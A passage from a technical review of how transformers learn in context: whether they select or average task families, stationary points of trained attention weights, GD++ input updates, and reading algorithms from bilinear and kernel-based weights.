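The model trained on both levels must therefore adapt to the noise in the prompt. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign of algorithm selection, but averaging would give nearly the same errors. Their baseline at each level is given the noise level. Because the penalty matters so much here, a model can match that baseline at both levels only if the level is nearly certain from the prompt. In that case, the Bayes average puts nearly all its weight on one ridge regression.

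Their other mixture, of linear regression and linear classification, has the same limitation. Classification labels are always 1 or −1, so a single label of 0.37 rules out classification, and from then on selecting and averaging give the same prediction. Bai and colleagues leave open how their trained models work internally.

### Why averaging comes to look like selection

Suppose half the tasks have the form y = wx and half y = wx², where w is standard normal and the label noise has variance 1. Half of the n example inputs are 1, with label 1, and the other half are −1, with label −1. The query is 2.

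The linear family predicts 2n/(n + 1). The quadratic family predicts 0, because the positive and negative labels cancel. The posterior odds in favour of the linear family are

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{n^2}{2(n+1)}\Big),$$

which grow roughly as $e^{n/2}$.

| Examples | Probability of the linear family | Prediction by selection | Prediction by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.661 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.832 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
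| 8 | 0.972 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| 16 | 0.9995 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

Selecting and averaging differ even less in loss than in their predictions. On these prompts, selecting the more likely family instead of averaging raises the expected squared error by 7% with two examples and by 0.4% with eight. A trained model's approximation error could easily hide increases this small.

For two families, the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let p be the probability of the likelier family and Δ the difference between the two predictions. Not knowing the family adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the Bayes predictor's error. Selection adds a further (1 − p)²Δ², which is (1 − p)/p times the first increase, or 43% of it for p = 0.7 and 11% for p = 0.9.

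### Measurements that can separate them

The most direct way to distinguish selection from averaging is to use short or ambiguous prompts, for which the families disagree about the query and the posterior is not close to 0 or 1. If the families predict a and b and the model predicts ŷ, then (ŷ − b)/(a − b) is the weight the model implicitly gives to the first family. This weight follows the posterior if the model averages, but if the model selects, it jumps from 0 to 1 when the evidence begins to favor the first family. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) applies this idea to nested families, where one family contains another, and compares a transformer's implicit posterior with the exact one.

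Another test is to shuffle the examples, since the Bayes predictor ignores their order. A network that validates candidate algorithms on held-out examples, as in the construction of Bai and colleagues, can change its prediction when a fitting example and a held-out example are swapped. The test is imperfect because the predictions of a model with causal attention may depend slightly on order whatever algorithm it runs.

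One could also search the network's activations for validation losses, but finding them would not show whether the network selects one family or averages over several. The probability of all the labels under a family is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier examples, so a network that computes posterior weights might also store each family's prediction errors. A researcher would have to change the stored errors and see whether the output shifts gradually or switches.

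### Mixtures of linear and nonlinear families

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected error into the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayes predictor's. The posterior variance is the Bayes predictor's own error, which training cannot reduce.

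They prove that the part of the posterior variance that comes from uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that each new example favours the true family by at least a fixed amount on average. This theorem is about the Bayes predictor, so it applies to any architecture. Their bound on the Bayes gap covers only a simplified transformer that averages learned features of the examples with equal weights, so the "provably" in the title doesn't extend to softmax attention.

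The experiments used a standard 12-layer GPT-2 model and five-dimensional inputs. Half the tasks were linear in the inputs, and the other half were linear in the inputs' hyperbolic tangents. The model's error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor. After three or four examples, both the model's error and the regression coefficients that Wakayama and Suzuki inferred from its outputs were close to those of a Bayes predictor given the task family.

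These two families are easy to tell apart mainly because their coefficients had different means, 3 in the linear family and −3 in the tanh family. Labels therefore usually rose with the inputs in the linear family and fell in the tanh family. The experiment shows that a transformer can identify a family from a few examples, but it provides little evidence about whether a transformer can tell a line from a curve.

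A harder experiment added a third family, linear in the features x|x|, and varied the label noise. The table gives the mean squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Noise | Examples | Transformer | Bayes predictor | Bayes predictor that knows the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
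| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

The first row is the most informative about selection. Not knowing the family raises the Bayes predictor's error by about 14, and the transformer's error is only 1.1 above that raised level, or 8% of the increase. This percentage is between 3% and 9% across the three noise levels tested. By the two-family formula, a model that always selected the likeliest family would have so little additional error only if one example usually made that family more than 90% certain. This favours averaging, though not decisively, because the experiment had three families and the certainty varies between prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki did not include a baseline that selects a family, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.

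Longer contexts are less useful. With five examples and noise of 0.1, the transformer's excess error is about half the error added by not knowing the family, but ordinary approximation error could account for all of it. Not knowing the family can also add substantial error even when the posterior is concentrated. In the same row, the wrong families had an average posterior probability of only 0.1%, yet the Bayes predictor's error was eight times that of the predictor that knew the family, because mistakes about the family were rare but still produced large errors.

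### When a simpler explanation suffices

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on two families of noise-free linear tasks, one of which contains the other. The tasks are in d dimensions, with d = 10 or 20. Half use all d coordinates and half use only the first d/2. If a prompt from the simpler family has at least d/2 but fewer than d examples, solutions of both kinds fit it perfectly but usually give different predictions for the query. The trained model's predictions were much closer to those of the least-squares solution in d/2 dimensions.

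Deora and colleagues explain this as Bayesian averaging with a built-in penalty for complexity. The complex family spreads its probability over more label patterns, so it assigns less to any pattern that the simple family can also produce.

For most of these prompts, though, the posterior probability of the simple family is 1, so selecting and averaging give the same prediction. With noise-free labels and more than d/2 examples, a task that uses all d coordinates has probability zero of producing labels that the first d/2 coordinates can fit exactly.

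Selection and averaging give different predictions at d/2 examples or fewer. With d = 2 and one example with input (1, 1) and label 1, the simple family has a posterior probability of only 52%. For the query (0, 1), the simple family predicts 0 and the complex family predicts 0.5, so selection gives 0 and averaging gives 0.24. Deora and colleagues measured the distance from the model's predictions to each least-squares solution, but not to their weighted average, which is needed to distinguish selection from averaging on short prompts.

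They found the same preference in Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the previous k symbols, where k is the chain's order. A model trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 predicted from the frequencies of symbol pairs when the context came from an order-1 chain, and from the frequencies of four-symbol strings when it came from an order-3 chain.

When the true chain has the higher order, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the sequence length T. They grow more slowly when it has the lower order, because the higher-order family can also represent it and only the complexity penalty separates the two families. With two symbols and orders 1 and 2, the approximation that Deora and colleagues use makes the odds for order 1 grow only in proportion to T. The exponential theorem of Wakayama and Suzuki does not cover this case, because each new symbol favours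 the simpler family by a shrinking amount.

The model learned order-1 prediction even when only 10% of the training sequences had order 1, but as that share rose, it learned order 3 more slowly and sometimes failed to learn it. Changing the mixture changes the prior, which shifts the Bayes predictor's log-odds by a constant. The evidence in a long context soon outweighs that constant, so Bayesian inference doesn't predict the difficulty with order 3, which is a failure of training.

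Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. When the examples fitted both copying the first bit and taking a majority vote of three bits, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. This is only weak evidence of a preference for simplicity, because the simple rule always used the first bit, so a preference for that position would give the same result. Each setting also had only 50 prompts.

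### A selection circuit for token sequences

*Selective Induction Heads* examines the network's internals, but for token sequences rather than regression. Each token depends on the one k positions before it, and this lag k varies between sequences. The transition probabilities stay the same, so the network can store them in its weights.

In the constructed transformer, the first layer scores each candidate lag at every position by how probable it makes the observed token, relative to the other lags. The second layer averages these scores over the sequence. The third gives lag k, with average score s_k, the weight

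$$\frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_m e^{\beta s_m}}$$

and copies the tokens at the corresponding positions in these proportions.

The constant β determines whether the circuit selects or averages. If two lags have average scores of 0.55 and 0.45, β = 10 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, while β = 100 gives the better lag more than 99.99%. The construction used 100, and the trained models also learned large values, so they mostly select. The same average scores give the same weights after ten tokens as after a thousand, whereas a Bayesian posterior also depends on the amount of evidence.

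For lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention maps of trained transformers were nearly identical to the constructed ones in the first and third layers. The second layer's maps had a similar diagonal pattern but differed in detail. When the second layer had only one head, trained models beat the corresponding construction by combining the scores in a way the paper could not interpret. Even here, where the circuit is visible, whether the models select or average depends on the task. With just two possible lags, their accuracy on short sequences was closer to that of Bayesian averaging than to that of picking the likeliest lag.

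In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, every sequence mixes several lags in its own proportions, so no single lag is correct. The construction for this task uses the same formula for the final weights, with β adjusted. Trained three-layer models matched the construction's predictions and attention patterns. They were close to the Bayes predictor on short sequences but did worse than it on long ones, where a single estimation step is too crude. Nearly the same circuit can therefore select or average, depending on how sharp the final softmax is. Neither study tests whether a similar circuit chooses between regression algorithms.

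### Tasks outside the training mixture

The preference for simpler explanations disappears if training includes no simpler tasks. When Deora and colleagues trained a model only on order-3 chains, it used order-3 statistics even on order-1 sequences. The regression model trained only on d-dimensional tasks likewise kept using the d-dimensional solution. Exact Bayesian inference would do the same, because its prior would contain no simpler family.

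Tests on unseen orders are harder to interpret. The model trained on orders 1 and 3 used order-3 statistics for order-4 sequences. On order-2 sequences, its predictions were not clearly closer to either order-2 or order-3 statistics. With 300 symbols, the relative gap between the closest and second-closest statistic was 0.11, compared with 1.62 on order-1 sequences and 1.07 on order-3 sequences. This looks like weaker selection, but the Bayes predictor for the training mixture has no order-2 option either. It would use smoothed order-3 statistics, and Deora and colleagues compared the model only with unsmoothed frequencies.

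*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) also describes selection as a narrow capability that comes from the training mixture.

A change in the inputs is a separate problem from a new family. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that if only the input distribution changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This upper bound does not imply that the gap grows, although they read it as growing in proportion to the shift. The constant depends on how sharply the network responds to its inputs, so a model with a small Bayes gap on its training distribution can still have a large one after a modest shift.

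## What training finds: stationary points and measured weights

A trained model's predictions are usually compatible with several algorithms, so Cheng and colleagues also studied its weights. They proved that weights that implement functional gradient descent are a stationary point of the in-context loss, where the loss has zero gradient. They then trained small networks and found that most of the measured weights came close to this prediction. The theorems do not show that the stationary point is the best setting of the weights, or that training reaches it.

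### What the theorems assume

The inputs must be distributed the same way in every direction, apart from a linear stretch. Each input has the form $x_i=\Sigma^{1/2}\xi_i$, where Σ is a fixed invertible matrix, and rotating or reflecting all the ξ_i together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, the ξ_i can be standard normal or uniform on a sphere. The covariance of the inputs is then proportional to Σ.

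The covariance of the labels must also stay the same when all the ξ_i rotate. This holds for a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the inner products ⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩, and for two-layer ReLU networks with random normal weights. It fails for the mixed labels in the two-head experiment because their kernel treats some coordinates differently from others. No other property of the labels matters, because the network's output is linear in them and the loss is a squared error.

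The value matrix must have the form

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}A&0\\0&-r\end{pmatrix},$$

so a layer can change the inputs through A and the labels through r, but can't mix the two.

Finally, the scores must stay the same if we multiply every query by $S^{\top}$ and every key by $S^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $S$. Linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax scores satisfy this because they depend only on inner products between keys and queries. Kernels based on distance, such as the Gaussian, do not, because doubling the keys and halving the queries changes the distances between them while preserving their inner products.

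This last assumption is stronger than necessary. The proofs by Cheng and colleagues apply it only to rotations and reflections, which also preserve distances, so the same argument covers the Gaussian kernel. This may also explain why the trained operators of Mishra and colleagues aligned even for the three kernels that violated their version of the assumption. Two of those kernels depend only on the distance between the input functions or on their norms, so rotations leave them unchanged.

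### The predicted weights and the symmetry argument

Theorem 1 covers networks that keep the inputs fixed, with A = 0 in every layer. It predicts stationary points at which, in each layer,

$$W_K=c\,\Sigma^{-1/2},\qquad W_Q=b\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where b and c are numbers that may differ between layers. The product $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ is then proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the input covariance up to scale. These weights undo the stretch, so the network compares ξ_i with ξ_j, the same quantities that determine the label covariance. If the score function is a kernel and b equals c, each layer takes a functional gradient step. Theorem 2 lets A vary and predicts the same keys and queries, together with A = aI, a multiple of the identity.

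The proof is easiest to follow when Σ is the identity. Suppose all the key and query matrices are multiples of the identity, and we perturb one of them slightly in the direction of some matrix R. Rotating all the inputs by an orthogonal matrix U leaves the data distribution and the unperturbed scores unchanged, and only replaces R by $U^{\top}RU$. The loss must therefore change at the same rate along R and along $U^{\top}RU$, for every U.

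In two dimensions, let R be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, which strengthens one coordinate and weakens the other. A quarter turn swaps the coordinates and turns R into −R. The loss can change at the same rate in two opposite directions only if that rate is zero.

In general, the rate of change is linear in R, so we can replace R with the average of $U^{\top}RU$ over all U, which is (tr R/d) I, where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. Therefore only the part of R proportional to the identity can affect the loss to first order, and the gradient is a multiple of the identity. Weights that start in this form keep it throughout training by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

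The problem then reduces to a few numbers per layer. As long as the gradient with respect to these numbers stays above some fixed size, the loss falls at or above some fixed rate. Since a squared error can't become negative, the gradient must eventually become arbitrarily small.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

The formal theorems state only that the gradient norm can be made arbitrarily close to zero within the predicted family, and the weights might have to grow without bound for it to approach zero. The statement also has a trivial solution. If all keys and queries are zero, a small change to either one alone leaves every score unchanged, so the gradient with respect to both is zero. With softmax scores, such a network averages all the labels equally, regardless of how the examples relate to the query, yet it satisfies the theorem once its step sizes are tuned.

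The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem. The gradient flow can start from any weights in the family, including those that implement a good version of functional gradient descent, and it never increases the loss. The family therefore contains weights where the gradient is almost zero and the loss is no higher than at the starting point.

The solutions may not be minima, although the headings in the paper's appendix call them locally optimal. Symmetry only rules out first-order improvements, and a change that breaks the symmetry might lower the loss at second order.

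A linear example shows that the best weights can break the symmetry. Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, analysed a linear transformer whose two layers share the same weights, trained on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs. The global minimisers are all diagonal matrices when there are fewer than 15 examples, but with 15 or more they also have a skew-symmetric part, which rotates each gradient step.

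A small calculation shows how a rotation can help. Suppose the squared error on the examples has curvature 2 in one direction and ½ in the other. With the same step size for both steps, the best choice is 0.8, and two steps leave 36% of the error in each direction. Now replace 0.8 by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates the gradient by about 37 degrees. Two identical steps then remove the error completely. Rotating the other way works equally well, so the data can be symmetric while the best weights are not. With long contexts the two curvatures become more equal, and the rotation that achieves this shrinks.

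Ott's result is consistent with the theorems, which claim something weaker than optimality. It also depends on the layers sharing weights, whereas the networks of Cheng and colleagues have separate weights in each layer. With separate weights, two layers could use step sizes of ½ and 2 to remove the same error without any rotation.

### How close the trained weights came

Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs with 30 examples per prompt. The matrix Σ had eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.25, 2.25 and 1, along axes that they drew at random for each of three runs. They initialized the weights as random Gaussian matrices and trained them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The starting weights were therefore outside the symmetric family, and the theorems do not guarantee that training will move towards it.

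The scores depend on the keys and queries only through the product $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, so they rescaled this product to

$$M=\Sigma^{1/2}\,W_K^{\top}W_Q\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

which should be a multiple of the identity if the prediction is right. They measured its distance from that form by

$$\operatorname{dist}(M)=\min_{\alpha}\frac{\|M-\alpha I\|_F}{\|M\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The best α is the average of the diagonal entries. The following reference values help to interpret the scale.

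| Rescaled product M | Distance |
|---|---|
| Any nonzero multiple of the identity | 0 |
| Diagonal, with entries 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.5 | 0.18 |
| $\Sigma^{1/2}$, where the weights undo only half of the stretch | 0.30 |
| Σ, where the weights ignore the stretch | 0.51 |
| A typical random matrix | About 0.98 |

The distance kept falling towards zero in most cases, across different combinations of label kernel and score function. A few matrices levelled off at about 0.2, in two combinations with fixed inputs and one where the inputs could change. The figure captions describe every matrix as converging, but the main text reports these exceptions.

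A distance of 0.2 is fairly small, well below the 0.51 of a network that ignores the stretch. It corresponds to one coordinate having slightly more than one and a half times the weight of the others. But the published curves are averages over three runs, so 0.2 could mean that two runs matched the prediction and one missed it by 0.6. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether the deviation comes from slow optimisation or a different stationary point. One test would be to replace the deviating matrices with the nearest predicted ones, retune the remaining numbers and compare the loss.

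### What the distance leaves out

The distance ignores the scale of M. This doesn't matter with linear or ReLU scores, because rescaling the keys and queries by a positive factor only changes the step size. With exponential or softmax scores, rescaling changes the width of the kernel. Theorem 1 allows a different scale in each layer, so a network with these scores can match the theorem's prediction exactly while taking each layer's functional gradient step in a different RKHS, rather than in a single RKHS as the original construction does.

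The distance also does not depend on the sign, so a negative multiple of the identity has distance 0 even though the layer then gives the most weight to the examples least similar to the query. Training can produce such layers, as it did in the runs by Dragutinović and colleagues that eliminated the labels of distant examples.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single softmax layer on linear regression from random starting weights and found that both the sign and the scale of the weights matter. With two heads, each head's key-query matrix became nearly a multiple of the identity, positive in one head and negative in the other. Each head's weight on the labels had the same sign as its key-query matrix, and the two weights summed to about zero. As in the two-head construction for softmax scores, this approximates one linear gradient step,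 here with the example inputs centred on their mean. A layer with one head learned a kernel-weighted average of the labels. The key-query matrices have the same shape in both models, so the shape alone isn't enough to tell whether a softmax layer is smoothing the labels or taking a linear gradient step.

When the inputs had unequal variances, the key-query weights in the multi-head model also adapted to the covariance. This result, from a standard softmax layer, supports Cheng and colleagues' prediction, though only for linear targets.

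The predicted form also follows from symmetry, not from anything specific to gradient descent. Within the restricted architecture, however, we can infer a good deal about the algorithm from this form. If the inputs stay fixed, the score function is a kernel, and M is a positive multiple of the identity, the layer can only add a multiple of the kernel-weighted residuals, which is a functional gradient step when r is positive. In that case, the measurements show that training has found the right notion of similarity between inputs.

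The choice of score functions limits how far this conclusion extends. The description of the training setup lists linear, ReLU and softmax scores, and in five dimensions only the linear score is a valid kernel. If the weight measurements used just these three, they confirm the predicted matrices for nonlinear scores but don't include a nonlinear layer that performs exact functional gradient descent.

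### When attention also changes the inputs

If training can adjust A, each layer updates the inputs and the labels with the same scores. Write h_ij for the score between example i and column j, and s_j for the label entry of column j. With A = aI, the layer computes

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j+a\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad s_j\leftarrow s_j-r\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{ij}\,s_i .$$

The network therefore alternates between taking a step on the residuals and changing the inputs, and the next layer computes its scores from the changed inputs. The last layer's A has no effect, because no later layer uses the inputs it changes. Cheng and colleagues measured A in the first two layers, and in most cases it approached a multiple of the identity, as Theorem 2 predicts. The multiple was often nonzero, so the trained networks changed their inputs.

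For linear scores, this algorithm is essentially GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues identified in trained linear transformers. These models generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. GD++ matched them almost perfectly once every layer had its own step size and its own γ in the input update

$$x_j\leftarrow\Big(I-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)x_j .$$

The update shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If the matrix $\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$ has an eigenvalue λ, the update changes it to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.4, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.25 become 0.36 and about 0.20, so their ratio falls from 4 to 1.8 and gradient descent converges faster.

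The gain grows quickly with depth. After L plain gradient steps, the remaining error in each direction is a polynomial of degree L in λ. Each input update triples the degree of the current eigenvalue as a function of the original one. Three layers of GD++ can therefore produce a polynomial of degree 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, compared with 3 for plain descent. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that, with suitable parameters, GD++ reaches a relative error of ε in a number of layers of order

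$$\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where κ is the condition number of $\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$. Going from an error of ε to ε² takes only a constant number of extra layers, as in Newton's method. Plain gradient descent needs about twice as many layers for the same improvement.

Cheng and colleagues leave the interpretation for nonlinear scores to future work. The linear explanation doesn't carry over directly. One case uses the parabola points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) again, with exponential scores, r = 0.3 and query 0. If the first layer also changes the inputs with a = 0.1, the examples move from ±1 to ±1.235, while the query stays at 0. The condition number of the kernel matrix falls from 1.31 to 1.10, so later steps can converge faster. The improvement here comes from adding a multiple of the weighted sum to each input, whereas GD++ subtracts one.

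If later layers keep the new inputs, the limit also changes, and the prediction converges to 0.631 instead of the Bayes prediction of 0.648. In noise-free linear regression with enough examples, changing the inputs doesn't alter the limit, because the correct linear function still fits every example and the query. With a nonlinear kernel, the corrections no longer belong to a single RKHS. Faster convergence may matter more than this error in the limit when a network has only three layers, but the learned input changes may instead have another function, such as adapting the kernel to each prompt.

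### What later work has proved about training

In 2023 Cheng and colleagues listed global optimality and convergence as open problems. The strongest results since then apply to simpler settings.

For linear regression, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that the best single linear layer takes one gradient step, rescaled to suit the input distribution. It also gives a global minimiser for a single ReLU layer, similar in structure to the linear solution, when the inputs are normal with equal variance in every direction. For several linear layers, it proves only that the solutions it identifies are stationary points. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that this multi-layer analysis does not prove that any gradient-based method reaches those solutions.

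Sharing weights between layers makes the problem easier. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) studies a network that applies the same linear layer repeatedly to Gaussian inputs. The global minimisers are close to the inverse of the input covariance, and gradient flow converges to their neighbourhood when the input covariance is the identity. This is compatible with the rotation in Ott's minimisers as long as the rotation is small.

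The proof relies on gradient dominance, meaning that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The symmetry argument of Cheng and colleagues doesn't establish gradient dominance, and the solution with zero keys and queries shows that this condition can't hold everywhere for their loss.

*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) also proves convergence for deeper models by reducing the trainable parameters to two numbers. The loss still isn't convex, and the proof requires a suitable starting point and a sufficiently deep network.

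*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training softmax attention converges on a classification task. The model is trained to match a teacher that runs ordinary gradient descent. It can't do so exactly, so its training loss never reaches zero, and it learns normalised gradient descent instead. The loss isn't convex here either, but it satisfies a form of gradient dominance, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per training step.

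None of these convergence proofs covers the setting that Cheng and colleagues measured, in which a multi-layer network with nonlinear scores learns nonlinear regression functions from random starting weights. Even for linear attention, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies learning from rewards, proves convergence only for starting weights close to an optimum. It lists the extension to ReLU and softmax attention as an open problem.

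## How far the algorithm can be read from a trained model when targets are nonlinear

To recognise gradient descent in a trained network's weights, a researcher must know the score function, treat weights that compute the same thing as equivalent, and have a formula for the expected weights. The linear experiments of von Oswald and colleagues met all three conditions. Cheng and colleagues also met them for nonlinear targets, but only in networks without feed-forward layers and on data symmetric enough to yield a formula. In most other networks that learn nonlinear functions, at least one condition fails.

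### What the key and query matrices determine

Attention scores based on inner products depend on the key and query matrices only through their product $M=W_K^{\top}W_Q$. Suppose both matrices are the identity in two dimensions, and we rotate both by a quarter turn. $M$ stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the old and new key matrices, treated as lists of entries, is 0. Two training runs can therefore produce identical scores with key matrices that look unrelated.

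The product M determines whether the exponential scores $\exp(u^{\top}Mv)$ form a valid kernel. They do exactly when M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalue. M then equals $B^{\top}B$ for some matrix B, and the layer can run functional gradient descent with the kernel exp⟨Bu, Bv⟩. If M isn't symmetric, example 1 can affect example 2 more than example 2 affects example 1, and the construction no longer applies.

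Exponential scores are in one respect easier to read than linear ones, because the scale of M sets the kernel's width and a change in the step size can't cancel it. But softmax leaves part of M ambiguous if every column contains a constant entry, because M can then add a term that depends only on the column being updated, and the normalisation cancels that term.

Researchers usually lack the formula. The one Cheng and colleagues tested follows from rotational symmetry, so it doesn't apply when the target depends on some directions more than others.

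### Features and the kernel they define

When a feed-forward layer computes features m(x) and a linear attention layer fits the labels, the prediction depends on the features only through the kernel

$$\kappa(u,v)=m(u)^{\top}\,\Gamma\,m(v),$$

where the matrix Γ comes from the attention weights. Sun and colleagues write the prediction of their bilinear block in this form. For any invertible matrix T, a network could compute the features Tm(x) instead, replace Γ with $T^{-\top}\Gamma T^{-1}$, and make exactly the same predictions.

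For example, one network might compute x and x², with Γ equal to the identity. Another might compute x + x² and x − x², with Γ equal to half the identity. Both have the kernel uv + u²v², so they give the same output for every prompt. A search for a hidden unit that squares its input would find one only in the first network.

Comparing kernels therefore makes more sense than comparing individual features. It is also a stricter test than checking whether the features span the right functions. If Γ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the features x and x² still span the same functions, but the kernel becomes uv + 100u²v². A gradient step then changes the quadratic part of the prediction much more than the linear part.

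For a single block, a researcher can measure the kernel without examining the network's internals, because the derivative of the prediction with respect to the label y_i is κ(x_i, x_q)/n, regardless of the coordinates used to represent the features.

### Layers that change the inputs

If attention also changes the inputs, a later layer's weights no longer define a similarity between the original inputs. In the earlier parabola example, with exponential scores and a = 0.1, the first layer moved the examples from ±1 to ±1.235. This raises each example's similarity to itself in the second layer from 2.7 to 4.6. If each example appears three times in the prompt, the inputs move to ±1.705 and the similarity rises to 18.3. The second layer's weights are the same in both cases, so the kernel depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

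Cheng and colleagues can still write down the complete computation, because their predicted form has only a few numbers per layer. But researchers have no familiar algorithm to compare it with. This limit differs from the ambiguities above because the weights specify the computation completely.

### Reading a bilinear layer

Feed-forward layers are hard to read because of their activation functions. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), interpretability researchers have historically treated these layers as irreducible. Many instead look for features in a network's activations on a dataset, and the features they find may depend on that dataset. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that one can stack the weight matrices of a layer with a nonlinear activation into a single array, but that this array does not describe what the layer computes.

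Bilinear layers, such as those of Sun and colleagues, are an exception. Each of their outputs is a quadratic function $z^{\top}Bz$ of the column z, and we can take B to be symmetric. The feature x₁x₂ shows how this removes ambiguity. One weight row can select x₁ and the other x₂, or the reverse, or one can be doubled and the other halved. All of these choices give

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

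In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) analysed such matrices through their eigenvectors. For x₁x₂, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which corresponds to the identity

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often capture much of a layer's structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. But in a regression transformer, the eigenvectors of a single feature may mean little, because the attention layer can recombine the features.

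The kernel avoids this problem. If every feature is quadratic, κ(u, v) is a polynomial whose coefficients can be computed from the weights. For the features x + x² and x − x² above, κ has coefficient 1 for uv and for u²v², and 0 for the mixed terms, as it does for x and x². Researchers could compute this polynomial for a trained one-block model and compare it with the quadratic kernel in the construction of Sun and colleagues. This would extend to a nonlinear target the weight comparison that von Oswald and colleagues made for linear ones.

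The polynomial quickly becomes too large to read as models get deeper. A bilinear layer doubles the degree and a linear attention layer triples it, so a network of L blocks can have degree 6^L, which is 7,776 for five blocks.

Two such networks can still be compared. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity between two networks' functions under normally distributed inputs. They compute it layer by layer from the weights, without running the networks on data or writing out the full polynomial. The score is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor, even if the networks' weights differ.

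One of their experiments shows why tensor similarity can be better than comparing outputs. They trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but tensor similarity detected it and located it in the output for 9. Similarly, a transformer might follow gradient descent on ordinary prompts but not on unusual ones, and comparing outputs would reveal this only if the comparison included the unusual prompts.

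When the method compares whole networks, two networks that compute the same function score 1 even if their algorithms differ. For example, the metric would not distinguish a network with a quadratic kernel in its attention scores from one that gets the same function by computing quadratic features first. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the method as verifying that two networks have the same internal logic, which overstates what a whole-network comparison can show. Comparing individual layers gives more information about the algorithm.

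Scores below 1 also depend on the choice of inputs, even though the calculation uses no dataset. The functions x and x + x³ have a cosine similarity of 0.85 when x is standard normal, but 0.9997 when its standard deviation is 0.1.

The main drawback is that the network needs a special architecture. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also replace softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns. This suits the kernel account because, if the key-query product of each pattern is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, each pattern is a valid kernel, and so is their product. One head can then multiply two kernels, which parallel heads with ordinary linear scores cannot do.

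Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. But deployed language models mostly use gated layers with a nonlinear activation, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out, so a bilinear version has to be trained from scratch. From its weights we would learn about the new model, and only indirectly about the deployed one.

### Attention scores compared with ideal kernels

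In standard architectures, researchers often look at attention scores instead. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) did this for targets that depend on only two directions in a five-dimensional input space. The directions were the same in every task, so the network could learn them during training. Each target was a polynomial in these two directions, with six random coefficients that changed from task to task.

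The transformer had four layers with one head each. The first three used ReLU scores and the last used softmax. For 5,000 prompts with 16 examples each, Shen and colleagues correlated the last layer's scores with the weights that four standard estimators would give the examples. They repeated the experiment with linear targets and a two-layer network with linear attention. The table shows the average correlations.

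| Estimator | Nonlinear targets | Linear targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian average, two relevant directions | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Least squares, two relevant directions | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian average, all five dimensions | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Least squares, all five dimensions | 0.33 | 0.41 |

In both tasks, the estimators that use only the relevant directions match the scores better than their five-dimensional versions. This is good evidence that the networks learned which directions matter.

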